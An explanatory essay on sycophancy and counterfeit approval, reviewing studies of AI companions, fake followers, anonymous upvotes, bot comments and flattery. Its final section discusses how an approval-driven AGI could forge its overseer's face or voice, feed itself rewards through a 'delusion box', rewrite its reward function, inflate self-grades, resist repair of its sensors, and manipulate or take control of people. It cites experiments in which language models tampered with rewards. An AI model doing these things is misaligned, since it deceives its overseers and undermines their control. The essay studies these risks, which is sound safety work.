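Some people also find a companion easier to talk to. In a survey of young people in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, more than a third had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026). This may be worrying, but it may also be good news for a teenager who would otherwise confide in nobody. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said it had stopped them thinking about suicide. The survey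 had no comparison group, so we can't know what would have happened without the app, but if even a few of those students were right, the benefit was enormous.

Practice is another plausible benefit. A shy person can rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot without risking humiliation, and some American teenagers told Common Sense Media in 2025 that they had later used skills they practised this way. But rehearsal works only if the chatbot sometimes responds as a real person would. If someone rehearses an apology with a sycophantic chatbot, it may persuade them that they don't need to apologise.

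The best experiment on giving up AI is about ordinary assistants. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, a random group for two weeks and the others for one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the others, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again.

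The evidence for an effect on loneliness was moderate. A result that strong would turn up by chance about three times in a hundred, and participants knew which group they were in. But random assignment rules out the explanation that lonely people chose to use more AI.

Flattery and companionship probably had little to do with it, because 84% of the participants said they used AI most often for productivity. Participants described asking other people for help they would normally have got from the chatbot. Asking a colleague about a spreadsheet may lead to having lunch together. If that is the main mechanism, making chatbots less sycophantic wouldn't prevent the effect.

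These findings can be reconciled. A lonely person with no one to call might get comfort from a companion chatbot, while an office worker who asks a chatbot instead of a colleague loses some human contact. The comparison with YouTube is a fair test for the lonely person but a poor one for the office worker, who could have talked to someone instead.

### Which counterfeit it is

In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI called the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". "Disingenuous" usually describes someone who is hiding what he really thinks, which conflicts with the obvious view that a chatbot's praise is an empty cue, similar to a "like" from a bot.

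Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have attitudes. If it can, its flattery may be closer to an insincere cue. When a model in the essay test praises an essay that the user claims to have written, but criticises the same essay when it is attributed to a stranger, its praise doesn't reflect a stable assessment of the essay. A person who did this would be a flatterer, but the test doesn't show that the model is hiding a private opinion.

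If training instead gave a model real affection for every user, that affection would resemble induced approval, except that the developer would have induced it rather than the user. It would also give the user no reason to think well of himself in particular, because the model would have felt it for anybody.

For most practical purposes, a user doesn't need to know what a chatbot feels. Praise can be evidence that somebody esteems the writer and that the writing is good. A chatbot with no feelings could still provide evidence of quality if it praised good essays and criticised bad ones. A user could then reasonably take pride in her essay after reading the chatbot's assessment, without imagining that the chatbot was fond of her. Sycophancy makes praise unreliable as evidence of quality too, because the praise no longer depends on the essay.

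Companion chatbots are different because their users often want affection rather than an assessment. Someone who feels heard by a companion may believe that something is listening, or may know that it is software and feel better anyway, like people who write themselves compliments in fan fiction. The loneliness trials don't separate these possibilities. Whether the model has any attitude towards the user matters a great deal if she believes it is listening, because her comfort may depend on a false belief. A user who knows it is software has not been deceived, and the value of her comfort depends mostly on how it affects the rest of her life.

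## Experiments in which the approval was artificial

Someone who knows that a companion chatbot is software may enjoy its praise anyway. Adam Smith would have doubted that such enjoyment was worth much. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he distinguished between wanting praise and wanting to be praiseworthy, or to deserve praise whether or not anyone gives it. He thought a woman who wears make-up should take little pleasure in compliments on her complexion, because she knows what people would think if they saw her real skin. He wrote that groundless praise can give "no solid joy, no satisfaction that will bear any examination".

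Smith knew that some people enjoy groundless praise, but he called them vain. That makes his claim hard to refute, since he could dismiss anyone who enjoyed a meaningless compliment. The claim is easier to test if we separate the effects a compliment might have. It might give the recipient a moment's pleasure, change what she does next, or leave her with a settled belief that somebody esteems her. Smith could be right about the belief even if he was wrong about the pleasure.

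Smith's claim is also about people who know that the praise they receive is groundless, so testing it requires participants who know this. Experiments in which nobody notices the deception show how people respond to approval they believe is real, which they have no reason to discount.

### A hundred fake followers

In *Intrinsic versus Image-Related Motivations in Social Media* (2011), Toubia and Stephen described an early experiment in which the artificial approval went undetected. They published the final version of the paper as *Intrinsic vs. Image-Related Utility in Social Media* (2013). They created 100 Twitter accounts, half with men's names and half with women's, gave them profile pictures and had them tweet regularly. Over 50 days in late 2009, they gradually used these accounts to follow 100 randomly chosen active users. Another 1,255 active users were the control group. By the end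 of the study, the median treated user had 85 more followers than the median control user.

About 41% of the treated users posted more often afterwards than before, compared with 34% of the control group. A gap of that size would turn up by chance about one time in five.

Toubia and Stephen had reason to expect mixed results. People who enjoy having an audience should post more when it grows, but people who post to gain followers might post less, because the two-hundredth follower adds less status than the twentieth. The researchers therefore divided users into five groups by their initial number of followers. The fake followers made users in the second-lowest group more likely to increase their posting, and users in the second-highest group, who began with about 126 followers on average, less likely to do so. The other three groups showed no clear change.

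If the researchers had chosen these five groups in advance, two results this strong would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. But each group contained only about 20 treated users, and the researchers could have divided the users in many other ways. The safest reading is that 100 extra followers had no large effect on the average user and may have pushed some users in opposite directions.

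### One anonymous upvote

Jiang (2024), in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, tested a much smaller amount of approval on many more people, using Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions and vote on the answers. Each upvote gives an answer's author 10 reputation points, and points unlock privileges such as commenting on any post. Between August 2023 and January 2024, Jiang sampled 12,182 users who had posted an answer three days earlier and gave one anonymous upvote to about half of them, chosen at random. Jiang cast the votes by hand from accounts that had earned the right to vote by answering questions.

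| Time since sampling | Answered again without the upvote | Increase due to the upvote | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 17.8% | 2.7 points | 15% |
| 14 days | 22.9% | 4.0 points | 17% |
| 21 days | 26.1% | 4.2 points | 16% |
| 120 days | 43.2% | 4.2 points | 10% |

A single upvote therefore made people noticeably more likely to do unpaid work for strangers. The gap was still there after four months, which suggests that the upvote produced additional contributors rather than just hurrying people who would soon have answered anyway. It doesn't show that the upvote was still motivating anyone by then, because a user who answered once was counted from then on.

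The extra answers probably didn't come from extra readers. Stack Overflow's front page puts recently active questions first, so one upvote barely changes who sees an answer. Authors also get no email about upvotes, and the treated users were no more likely than the others to log in at least once over the next three weeks.

But reputation points unlock privileges, so people might have been responding to the points and not to the approval. For about a quarter of the sample, ten points would be enough to unlock a new privilege, leaving them further from the next one. The rest would move closer to their next privilege. The upvote had a positive effect on both groups, only slightly larger for those who moved closer. Jiang then fitted a model of users' motives. In simulations, contributions fell to 84% of their normal level when users stopped caring about privileges, and to 26% when they stopped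 caring about social rewards. These numbers depend heavily on the model, and its "social" category includes the pleasure of helping people as well as the wish for their approval.

It is debatable whether these upvotes were counterfeit. Jiang upvoted only answers that had gone three days without a negative score, and designed the experiment to avoid deception. This selection made an upvote slightly informative, like applause from the claque leader who refused to support bad singers. But the upvotes were assigned at random among eligible authors, so receiving one didn't show that Jiang thought more of that answer than of another. An author who took the upvote as thanks from a programmer was mistaken, even if the answer deserved thanks. In Smith's terms, many of these authors were probably praiseworthy but had not received the kind of praise they supposed.

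The upvote also made recipients about 7% more likely to upvote someone else's post and about 20% more likely to downvote one. They seem to have become more active in general rather than more generous. Some may also have voted because the upvote brought them to the 15 points Stack Overflow requires before a user can upvote.

### A thousand bots with something nice to say

In *Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023), all the added approval came from bots. The experiment covered twelve Reddit forums on topics such as cats, wildlife photography and old pictures of people looking cool. Software detected new posts and assigned 1% to receive three comments and another 1% to receive six, leaving the other 98% alone. An OpenAI language model wrote short, positive comments based on each post's title and up to a hundred words of its text, and a network of about 1,000 bot accounts posted them at random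 intervals. Srinivasan tracked about 90,000 users, so each of the two treatment groups had fewer than a thousand people.

Users who received three comments produced about 15% more content over the following week. The increase was similar for the number of posts, the chance of posting at all, and the main measure, which gave more weight to posts that other people upvoted. The quality of the posts didn't clearly change.

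Most of these users presumably thought they had amused or interested some strangers. The artificial comments changed what they did, but the prospect of a conversation may have mattered as much as the praise, because a comment gives people something to reply to and a follower or an upvote does not.

Six comments had no effect on average. Diminishing returns alone wouldn't explain this, because six comments should still have worked at least about as well as three. (Diminishing returns do seem to apply to real upvotes on Reddit, where the first 20 did much more to encourage posting than the next 200.) Srinivasan's explanation is that the larger number made people suspicious. Readers downvoted the comments in the six-comment group more often and upvoted them less, and posters were less likely to reply. Replies were 61% more likely to contain "bot", "bots" or "ChatGPT", though such replies were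 rare in both groups. The commenting accounts were only a few months old, with random names and no profile pictures, so six of them on the same post may have looked suspicious.

To check this explanation, Srinivasan split the treated posts by whether their comments had received more or fewer downvotes than average. Comments with fewer downvotes seemed to increase posting, and those with more seemed to reduce it.

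This is much weaker evidence than the comparison between three comments and none, because the software randomly assigned who got comments but not how readers would receive them. Suppose half the posts are in friendly forums, where 40% of authors post again within a week, and half are in harsh ones, where 20% do. The comments have no effect on whether authors post again, and readers downvote them only in the harsh forums. Then 30% of authors in the control group will post again, compared with 40% of those with well-received comments and 20% of those with badly received ones. Well-received comments will appear to raise posting by ten percentage points and badly received ones to lower it by ten. Comparing everyone assigned three comments with everyone assigned none avoids this problem, because random assignment gives each group a similar mix of forums.

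Anyone who read the comments could downvote them, so the downvotes show that some readers disliked the comments, but not that the author of the post suspected anything. The failure of six comments could also be partly bad luck, given the size of the groups. Srinivasan had planned to treat 100,000 users and to give upvotes as well as comments. But Reddit's defences against vote manipulation caught the accounts that tried upvoting, and many of the commenting accounts were banned too. Suspicion is a plausible explanation for the results, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

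### Awards from a person or an open bot

None of the studies of likes compared people who believed their approval was real with people who knew it was artificial. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) came close. The researchers gave Reddit users an award that cost a dollar and appeared as a badge under the user's post or comment, and sent a private message with each one. Some messages began "Hi, Reddit stranger" and came from what looked like an ordinary person's account. Others began "I'm a bot, beep boop" and came from a plainly automated account.

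The message also gave a reason for the award, either praising the recipient's reasoning, empathy or moral integrity or explaining that the post had won a lottery. With two kinds of sender, four reasons and a control group that received nothing, the experiment had nine groups of about 270 contributions each, or 2,442 in total. Everybody could see the badge, but only the recipient could see who had sent it and why. Any difference between the effects of human and bot awards should therefore have come from what recipients believed, not from how they looked to others. The researchers had also invented the "human" sender, so that praise was counterfeit too.

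None of the eight awards made people post more over the next 12 hours. The bot's lottery award seemed to discourage posting, and its recipients wrote fewer and shorter contributions than the control group. But recipients were much more likely to send a private reply, usually a friendly one, if they thought the award came from a person. They replied to the "human" less often if the award was a lottery prize than if it praised their reasoning or integrity.

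The lottery result is shakier than it looks. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment really had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if this is below 0.05. Oda and colleagues compared eight awards with the control group. If none of them did anything and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one falling below 0.05 would be:

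1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

The researchers had planned to correct for the number of comparisons, but they reported uncorrected values after getting unexpected results. The strongest evidence against the bot's lottery award was a p-value of 0.009, for the total length of what people wrote. With eight comparisons, the planned correction would have required a value below 0.05 ÷ 8, or about 0.006. The result doesn't meet that threshold, and the study's many other comparisons would call for a stricter one. A machine announcing a random prize may put people off, but this experiment is only weak evidence that it does.

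The lack of any positive effect doesn't prove that awards are useless. An earlier experiment by Burtch and colleagues, with a sample three times as large and only one kind of award, found that anonymous awards did make Reddit users post more. Reddit has since replaced its award system, and Oda and colleagues suggest that the new, more commercial version may mean less to people. They add that a personal message may have seemed like an invitation to chat. Their tests covered only the first 12 hours, whereas on Stack Overflow the effect of an upvote kept growing for about three weeks.

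The replies are the most informative result because they suggest that recipients understood the two awards differently, even when their later posting was much the same. People evidently noticed who had sent the award, and many felt they owed thanks to a person but not to a bot.

### Praise that people knew was meaningless

In the laboratory, researchers can tell people that a compliment means nothing. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. Some received praise they believed reflected their performance, others received flattery they knew was unrelated to it, and the rest received neutral feedback.

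Participants who were flattered felt better, liked the computer more and enjoyed the interaction more than those who received neutral feedback. They also thought they had performed better, even though they knew the praise was no evidence of it. On the whole, flattery worked about as well as sincere praise.

The participants were pleased by praise they could see was groundless, which is awkward for Smith. But with only about 14 people in each group, flattery and sincere praise would have had to differ by roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation for the difference to count as significant. A moderate advantage for sincere praise could easily have gone unnoticed.

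Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues (2023), in *Sincere praise and flattery*, did find such an advantage. They had 34 students in a brain scanner look for a letter T among Ls. After each attempt, a cartoon face in one of three colours appeared. The flattering face showed "Excellent! Nice" whether the student had been fast or slow. The sincere face showed the same words after a fast answer but "Excellent! But slow" after a slow one. The third face showed only a row of Xs. The students had learned in earlier practice which colour gave which kind of feedback.

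Flattery pleased the students more than the Xs did, but less than sincere praise. The right nucleus accumbens, part of the region that also responds to likes, was more active after sincere praise than after flattery, even though about half of the sincere comments included a criticism.

Both faces were cartoons following a rule, so no one esteemed the students in either case. The sincere face was better only as a source of information, because its praise depended on the student's speed. People seem to value that information, as Smith would have expected, though he would not have expected empty praise to please them at all. Predictability could also explain the scans, since the flattering face always showed the same message and the nucleus accumbens tends to respond more to rewards that are harder to predict.

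Other experiments suggest that people can enjoy a computer's flattery without trusting it. A meta-analysis cited in *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* found that people generally like those who flatter them. *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?* (Lee, 2010) found that this held for computers too. Participants found a flattering computer more socially attractive than one that made generic comments, but they were also more suspicious of what it told them and more likely to reject its answers. The suspicion disappeared when they had to do another task at the same time.

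Smith said that groundless satisfaction won't bear examination, and Lee's participants may have been too distracted to examine the flattery. If so, flattery should work best on people who are paying the least attention, such as someone scrolling through notifications. Smith's claim doesn't match Lee's experiment exactly, because Lee measured how much participants trusted the computer's answers, not what they thought of themselves.

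Experience with computers doesn't seem to protect people from flattery either. *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005) summarises an earlier study by the same researchers, in which experienced computer users reacted to a computer's flattery much as people react to human flattery. They felt better, rated the computer's performance more highly and tended to believe what it told them. Inexperienced users did not react this way. Most people in an informal survey had expected the opposite, because they thought experienced users would be more aware that a computer is only a machine.

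Praise from a machine may also affect performance. In *Two is better than one*, people praised by two artificial agents improved more at a motor skill between practice sessions than people praised by one. The agents were obviously artificial, since they were animated figures or robots. Most of the evidence on openly artificial praise is people's reports of their feelings, whereas this study measured an overnight improvement, which people can't easily fake to please an experimenter.

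Even so, these are mostly small studies, and some related findings have not held up. Nass, Moon and Carney reported in *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999) that people were more polite about a computer when the computer itself asked for their opinion. In 2020 Leichtmann and Nitsch looked for a similar effect with robots, and their data didn't support it. The flattery result has more support, since several later studies found roughly similar effects, but they differ on who responds to flattery and whether it makes people more trusting.

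### Comfort that loses value with a label

More recent studies keep the words the same and change who people believe wrote them. They mainly concern empathy rather than praise. A person can sympathise with someone she doesn't admire, so these studies are only indirect evidence about esteem.

*AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) compared replies written by people with replies written by AI. The AI replies made recipients feel more heard, but recipients felt less heard once they learned that a reply came from AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and accurately labelled replies from humans and AI made people feel about equally heard.

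Rubin and colleagues ran a much larger series for *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), with nine studies and 6,282 participants according to the preprint. They showed people empathic replies that an AI had written and told some of them that the author was human. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care, as one would expect if people doubt that a machine has either. It appeared with long and short replies, quick and delayed ones, and several language models.

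Participants also found a supposedly human reply less empathic when they suspected that AI had helped with it. Like the downvotes on Reddit comments, this suspicion wasn't assigned at random, so a participant who found a reply cold for some other reason might have concluded that AI was involved. The comparison between the two labels doesn't have this problem.

When people could choose, they also consistently preferred a human for emotional engagement. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports this preference even among people who rated the AI's empathy as better. They may want more from a sympathetic message than its wording, such as knowing that somebody took the trouble to write it.

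These findings support a weaker version of Smith's view. A comforting message loses some of its value when people learn that nobody felt what it expresses, but keeps much of it. The findings also match the experiment on chatbots and quarrels, in which labelling a reply as human made people trust it more but didn't noticeably change how much its flattery swayed them.

An AI's lack of a mind seems to be an advantage when people want support after minor unpleasant experiences, such as rude remarks. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies of this with 3,341 employed adults in the United States. In three, people worried less about what their supporter thought of them if it was an AI, and this improved their well-being. In the other three, the AI exceeded people's low expectations of its empathy, which led them to rate its support as more effective.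 The studies measured only what people reported immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the benefits last.

This finding and the studies of labels can both be right, though they appear to conflict. Someone who has just been humiliated at work may mainly want to avoid being judged again, and a machine can offer that because she thinks it has no opinion of her. For the same reason, she can't take its kindness as a sign that it thinks well of her, so she feels real relief but not the pleasure of being esteemed.

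### What recipients came to believe

There is reasonably good evidence on how counterfeit approval affects momentary pleasure and behaviour. People enjoy praise they know is empty, though probably less than praise they can rely on, and fake approval can make them contribute more if they don't detect it. There is far less evidence on whether counterfeit approval gives people a settled belief that others esteem them.

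Jiang's model of Stack Overflow comes closest to describing how such a belief might form. In the model, users don't know how many upvotes their answers tend to get, so they estimate it from experience. They start with a guess, equivalent to having seen *k* upvotes on *m* imaginary answers. After *n* real answers with *S* upvotes in total, they expect their next answer to get:

expected upvotes = (*k* + *S*) ÷ (*m* + *n*)

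One artificial upvote adds 1 to *S*, so it raises the estimate by 1 ÷ (*m* + *n*). If *m* is 1, a user with one previous answer will expect half an upvote more for the next one, while a user with 19 previous answers will expect only a twentieth of an upvote more. Inexperienced users should therefore respond most, and Jiang found the largest effects among people with low to moderate experience or reputation.

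That fits the idea that the upvote changed what people believed about their audience. But ten points are a bigger share of a beginner's reputation, and a first sign of appreciation may be more exciting than the fiftieth. Jiang observed people's behavior but did not ask about their beliefs. Expecting more upvotes is also not quite the same as feeling esteemed.

Among the laboratory studies, Fogg and Nass's experiment came closest to showing a change of belief. Participants rated their own performance more highly after praise they knew was meaningless. If that finding is reliable, flattery can change a person's opinion of herself as well as her mood. But participants gave their ratings during a single session, perhaps while still in a good mood. Believing that you did well at a task is also different from believing that someone admires you for it.

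A follow-up to the Stack Overflow experiment could test Smith's claim more directly. A few months after giving the upvotes, researchers could ask recipients how much they thought other programmers valued their work, tell a random half of them that one of their upvotes had come from an experiment, and then ask everyone again. Smith would expect the people who learned this to lose whatever satisfaction the vote had given them. But they might keep some of it, particularly if the vote had encouraged them to write more answers and those answers had earned real upvotes.

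## Ways an approval-driven AGI could manufacture approval

Unlike the people in those experiments, who received counterfeit approval made by somebody else, an AGI could make its own. Suppose programmers give a brain-like AGI something like Approval Reward and put it to work in a laboratory run by a scientist called Hugh, whose approval is supposed to guide it. Its reward depends largely on how pleased Hugh seems. Good work is one way to make Hugh seem pleased, but a system that can plan may find others. Whether it would want to use them depends on how its reward works.

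### False faces and voices

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes sketches how programmers might install such a reward. Ordinary machine-learning software would detect human faces and speech. The programmers might look inside the AGI for its concepts of human emotions and label them. People would then talk to the AGI and say "great!" when it solved a problem.

The AGI could imitate most of this. It could play a recording of Hugh's delighted voice into its own microphone, or hold a generated video of his face up to its camera. If it had access to the software between the camera and the reward function, it could insert the video there without using a screen.

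If the reward responds directly to these signals, the AGI can trigger them itself and get as much reward as it likes without Hugh present. The signals would then be empty cues, because they wouldn't reflect any approval from Hugh. A forged email from Hugh would probably work less well, because the AGI has to interpret the words as praise and knows that it wrote them.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau analysed a general version of this trick using an imagined device, the delusion box, that sits between an agent and the world. At each step the agent acts on the world and sends the box a program, which can change the world's response before the agent sees it.

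They asked which of four kinds of idealised agent would use the box. Each agent considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, then chooses the action with the best expected result. No real computer could do this.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with its observations | Sets the reward to 1 |
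| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Writes those observations itself |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Makes its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many theories of its environment as it can | Does not use it consistently |

An AGI whose approval signal arrives through its sensors most resembles the reinforcement-learning agent. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box being there, and *r* the average reward it could earn honestly. Ring and Orseau compare two limits:

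value of using the box > *P* × 1

value of not using it < *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) × 1

The second line is generous to honesty, because it assumes that in a world with no box, honest work would earn the full reward. Even so, the agent prefers the box once:

*P* > 1 ÷ (2 − *r*)

An agent that honestly earns half the maximum reward will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists, and one that earns 90% will use it by the time it is 91% sure. An AGI that people already liked might therefore wait longer to use it, but only until it had better evidence that the box existed. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as sure as it needs to be.

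The goal-seeking agent cheats slightly differently. If its goal were to receive a thank-you note from Hugh, it would write the note itself.

The knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box because it learns nothing from the output of a program it wrote itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the box must be unable to generate purely random observations, which could keep surprising the agent indefinitely, and that the agent must not already be able to predict its environment. This agent is a poor model for an approval-driven AGI because it would be as interested in Hugh's anger as in his praise.

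*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that the arguments about the first three agents are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves call them "arguments". Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent assumes that it already knows its true environment, though they expect a learning version to behave similarly.

For an approval-driven AGI, the most important assumption is that reward is part of what the agent observes. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, uses the same assumption in a simple grid world. One tile lets the agent alter its sensors to always show a reward of about 10¹⁶, roughly the largest whole number the programming language can handle safely. An agent whose only goal is a high reading on that sensor has every reason to step on the tile, but an AGI whose reward depended on its beliefs about Hugh might have no reason to do so.

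### What the agent does after cheating

Ring and Orseau give a reason to doubt that an AGI watching fake videos of Hugh all day would be harmless. In the second half of their paper, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. They take a simple case in which the agent either stays as it is or turns into a program that always does the same thing and earns no reward. The reinforcement-learning agent can collect the full reward forever if it survives, so its best strategy is identical to that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code.

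Ring and Orseau compare this agent to a human drug user, except that the agent can still reason. It needs to overwrite only the reward, so it can still see everything else. The goal-seeking agent usually has to replace its whole view of the world, which makes it more vulnerable. It might first look for safety, which they suggest it could find by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

An AGI in this position would no longer need to please Hugh, but it would have a strong reason to stop him from repairing the camera. The formal result covers only the simple case and an agent that already understands its environment, but the reasoning behind it is hard to dismiss, because anything with a permanent supply of what it wants has a reason to protect that supply.

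### Changing the reward function

The AGI could also change the code that scores what its sensors detect. To do this, it would need write access to that code, a programmer it could persuade, or the chance to build a successor with different code. It would then get the maximum reward without any approval cue, so this hardly counts as counterfeit approval. The equivalent for a singer would be a drug that gave her the pleasure of applause in an empty theatre.

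Byrnes accepts that an AGI might eventually undo its programmers' choices by modifying itself or building successors. He thinks a design that worked at all would be stable, meaning the AGI would want to keep it, but says he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

Language models have done something similar. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that became steadily easier to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, although nobody had trained them to. They did this less than 1% of the time, but the researchers couldn't eliminate the behavior by retraining the models not to game the tasks or by training them to be harmless.

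The review's main reservation is that the series of tasks was artificial, and ordinary training may never resemble it. The review considers this experiment alongside a 2025 study in which reasoning models gamed their instructions, and describes the overall evidence as consistent, positive and weak.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) gave two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, a much easier opportunity. The models did a task and then graded their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality.

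The effect was largest for summarising news articles. When Llama's own grade decided its reward, the reward climbed to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries was only about 0.05. With outside grading, quality was about 0.20.

Part of that gap was ordinary overconfidence. Self-grades exceeded actual quality by about 0.92 when they decided the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37. That is still a large effect, and the drop in quality suggests that the model had largely stopped trying to write good summaries.

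The models inflated their grades much less when classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where the right answer is usually clear. Whether Hugh should be pleased with a piece of work is often as debatable as whether a summary is good, so an AGI that had any say in measuring his approval would have plenty of room to exaggerate it.

Mistral got 75% of its arithmetic problems right while inflating its grades. A system that cheats may therefore keep doing decent work, which would make the cheating harder to notice.

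This experiment is the closest real counterpart to the delusion box, since the agent chose the signal that determined its reward. But Africa and Ting had given it that control, so it didn't have to discover a weakness or break into anything.

### Simulated admirers and other AIs

An AGI with spare computing power could create an audience of simulated people, but this works only if its reward function counts their approval. Byrnes worries about a related error, in which an AGI cares so much about the welfare of teddy bears that it neglects people. The same error might let the AGI enjoy a puppet's approval.

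Praise from a simple simulated fan would be an empty cue. If the AGI simulated a fan in enough detail for it to have feelings, the admiration might be real. It would still be an extreme form of induced approval, because the AGI would have created the fan in order to be admired.

Existing AI agents would be cheaper to recruit. Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 for AI agents to post and vote on, gives some indication of what their approval is worth. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million Moltbook posts and 6.7 million comments. More than half of the posts and 97% of the comments had no upvotes. Posts received 163 upvotes for every downvote, so about 0.6% of votes were downvotes, compared with a typical 10–20% on Reddit. The account with the most karma, the site's popularity score, had written only four posts.

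Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the votes carry no signal about quality, partly because a post's length and links barely predicted its votes. Length and links are poor measures of quality, so the conclusion is a little too strong, but nothing in the data suggests that the votes reflect much esteem either.

They attribute the missing votes to the checklist that agents fetch from the site every 30 minutes or so and carry out. Commenting was on the checklist, while upvoting good posts was only general advice, which the agents mostly ignored. Agents followed such advice only once it became an explicit step. Anyone who controlled the checklist could therefore probably get upvotes from thousands of agents at once, with less effort than Levasseur needed to direct his hired applauders at the Opéra.

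Asking for votes may also work. In *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, Spinner and Illingworth describe a post whose writer predicted it would reach first place and apologised for tricking agents into upvoting it. The post then topped the site's rankings. They report 26,729 upvotes, but the highest count in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data is 7,858. People can also pose as agents on the site, so it is unclear whether agents or people voted.

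Researchers disagree about whether votes affect the agents that receive them. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents posted more after their most popular post, especially if they had high karma, and drifted away from the personas in their profiles. The main measure was the share of an agent's posts that came after its most popular one. But this share could be high even if agents ignored votes. If posts attracted more votes before the site filled up with spam, an agent's most popular post would tend to be early, and most of its posts would come later.

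*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) compares agents' real behaviour with a randomly shuffled version of the data and finds that upvotes and comments had a negligible effect on what agents wrote next. This test is the more convincing one, though it measures what agents write, not how often they write. A small effect is unsurprising, because nobody built these agents to want approval and the votes don't train them.

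### Flattering company and chosen approvers

The AGI could also collect real approval from people who are easy to please. Byrnes says powerful people often end up surrounded by flunkies, partly because they can choose their company and flattery is pleasant. The people around them also change their behavior, since almost everyone wants to please somebody important.

An AGI could raise its approval rate by avoiding people who are displeased with it, but it would need some freedom to decide whom it talks to. Suppose 1,000 people use it and 600 are pleased. If it stops dealing with the other 400, its approval rate rises from 60% to 100% without any improvement in its work.

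The remaining 600 may be sincere, in which case only the impression that they represent everyone is counterfeit. But once people notice that the AGI gives its admirers more help, some will pretend to admire it. Their praise would be an insincere cue that deceives the AGI itself.

Byrnes thinks programmers could use software that recognises particular people on video to choose whose approval the AGI wants. He points out that parents have no such control over whom their teenagers admire. If the AGI wants only Hugh's approval, it gains nothing from being flattered by a crowd of other people.

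But this kind of software identifies Hugh by his appearance, so an AGI that could generate a convincing video of him could satisfy it. The video would only have to fool the software, not Hugh's colleagues. Limiting approval to one person might even make forgery easier, because the AGI would have only one face and voice to practise copying.

The risk of forgery depends heavily on when the software is used. If it checks every reward for as long as the AGI runs, a good enough fake will always work. If programmers use it only early on, to make the AGI care about Hugh, the AGI might later want the real Hugh's approval and have no interest in a video of him. Byrnes doesn't say which he has in mind. Programmers could also protect the camera and its connection to the reward function, which would make forgery harder but give the AGI more reason to manipulate Hugh himself.

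Byrnes also doubts that programmers who choose Hugh as the approver can easily choose which of his values the AGI will pick up. Hugh may approve of honesty, but he will also approve of things that merely look honest to him. His expressed approval is the only thing all the rewarded moments have in common. Byrnes thinks an AGI would learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because Hugh's reaction depends on how it seems to him. He expects the resulting AGI to have an ordinary desire for status and be willing to lie and cheat for it.

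### Immediate and eventual approval

That leaves manipulating real people. Byrnes thinks an AGI will be sycophantic if it aims at immediate approval and will brainwash people if it aims at eventual approval.

If Hugh asks for a plan to keep future AIs under control, an AGI that wants him to be pleased today will write the plan he finds most convincing, which may not be the one most likely to work. Byrnes notes that specialists in this subject constantly disagree, so many of them must already find mistaken plans convincing.

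Rewarding the AGI only if Hugh still approves later, when he has seen how the plan turned out, would probably help with a weak system. But an AGI working towards Hugh's eventual approval benefits from anything that makes him more likely to approve. It could control what he hears in the meantime, or change what he cares about. If it were powerful enough, it could take over the world and make sure everybody was pleased with it.

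The second half of the argument depends on how much the AGI can do while it waits. Hugh's later judgement is probably more reliable than his first impression if the AGI can only send him text messages for a month, but it proves very little if the AGI has ten years and runs the news. Byrnes assumes an AGI that could disempower humanity if it wanted to. With a weaker one, some delay may well do more good than harm.

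Byrnes also considers an AGI that wants to see itself as a helpful assistant. He expects it to be sycophantic too, because most people don't think it is kind or helpful to keep arguing with someone who would like to drop the subject. In his imagined debate, an optimist replies that a sycophantic AGI could still be useful for tasks whose results people can check. Byrnes answers that he knows of no such task that would do enough to protect the world from other, more dangerous AGIs. Most users would set a much lower standard. A sycophantic AGI can still write software for them, for example, because they can check whether it runs.

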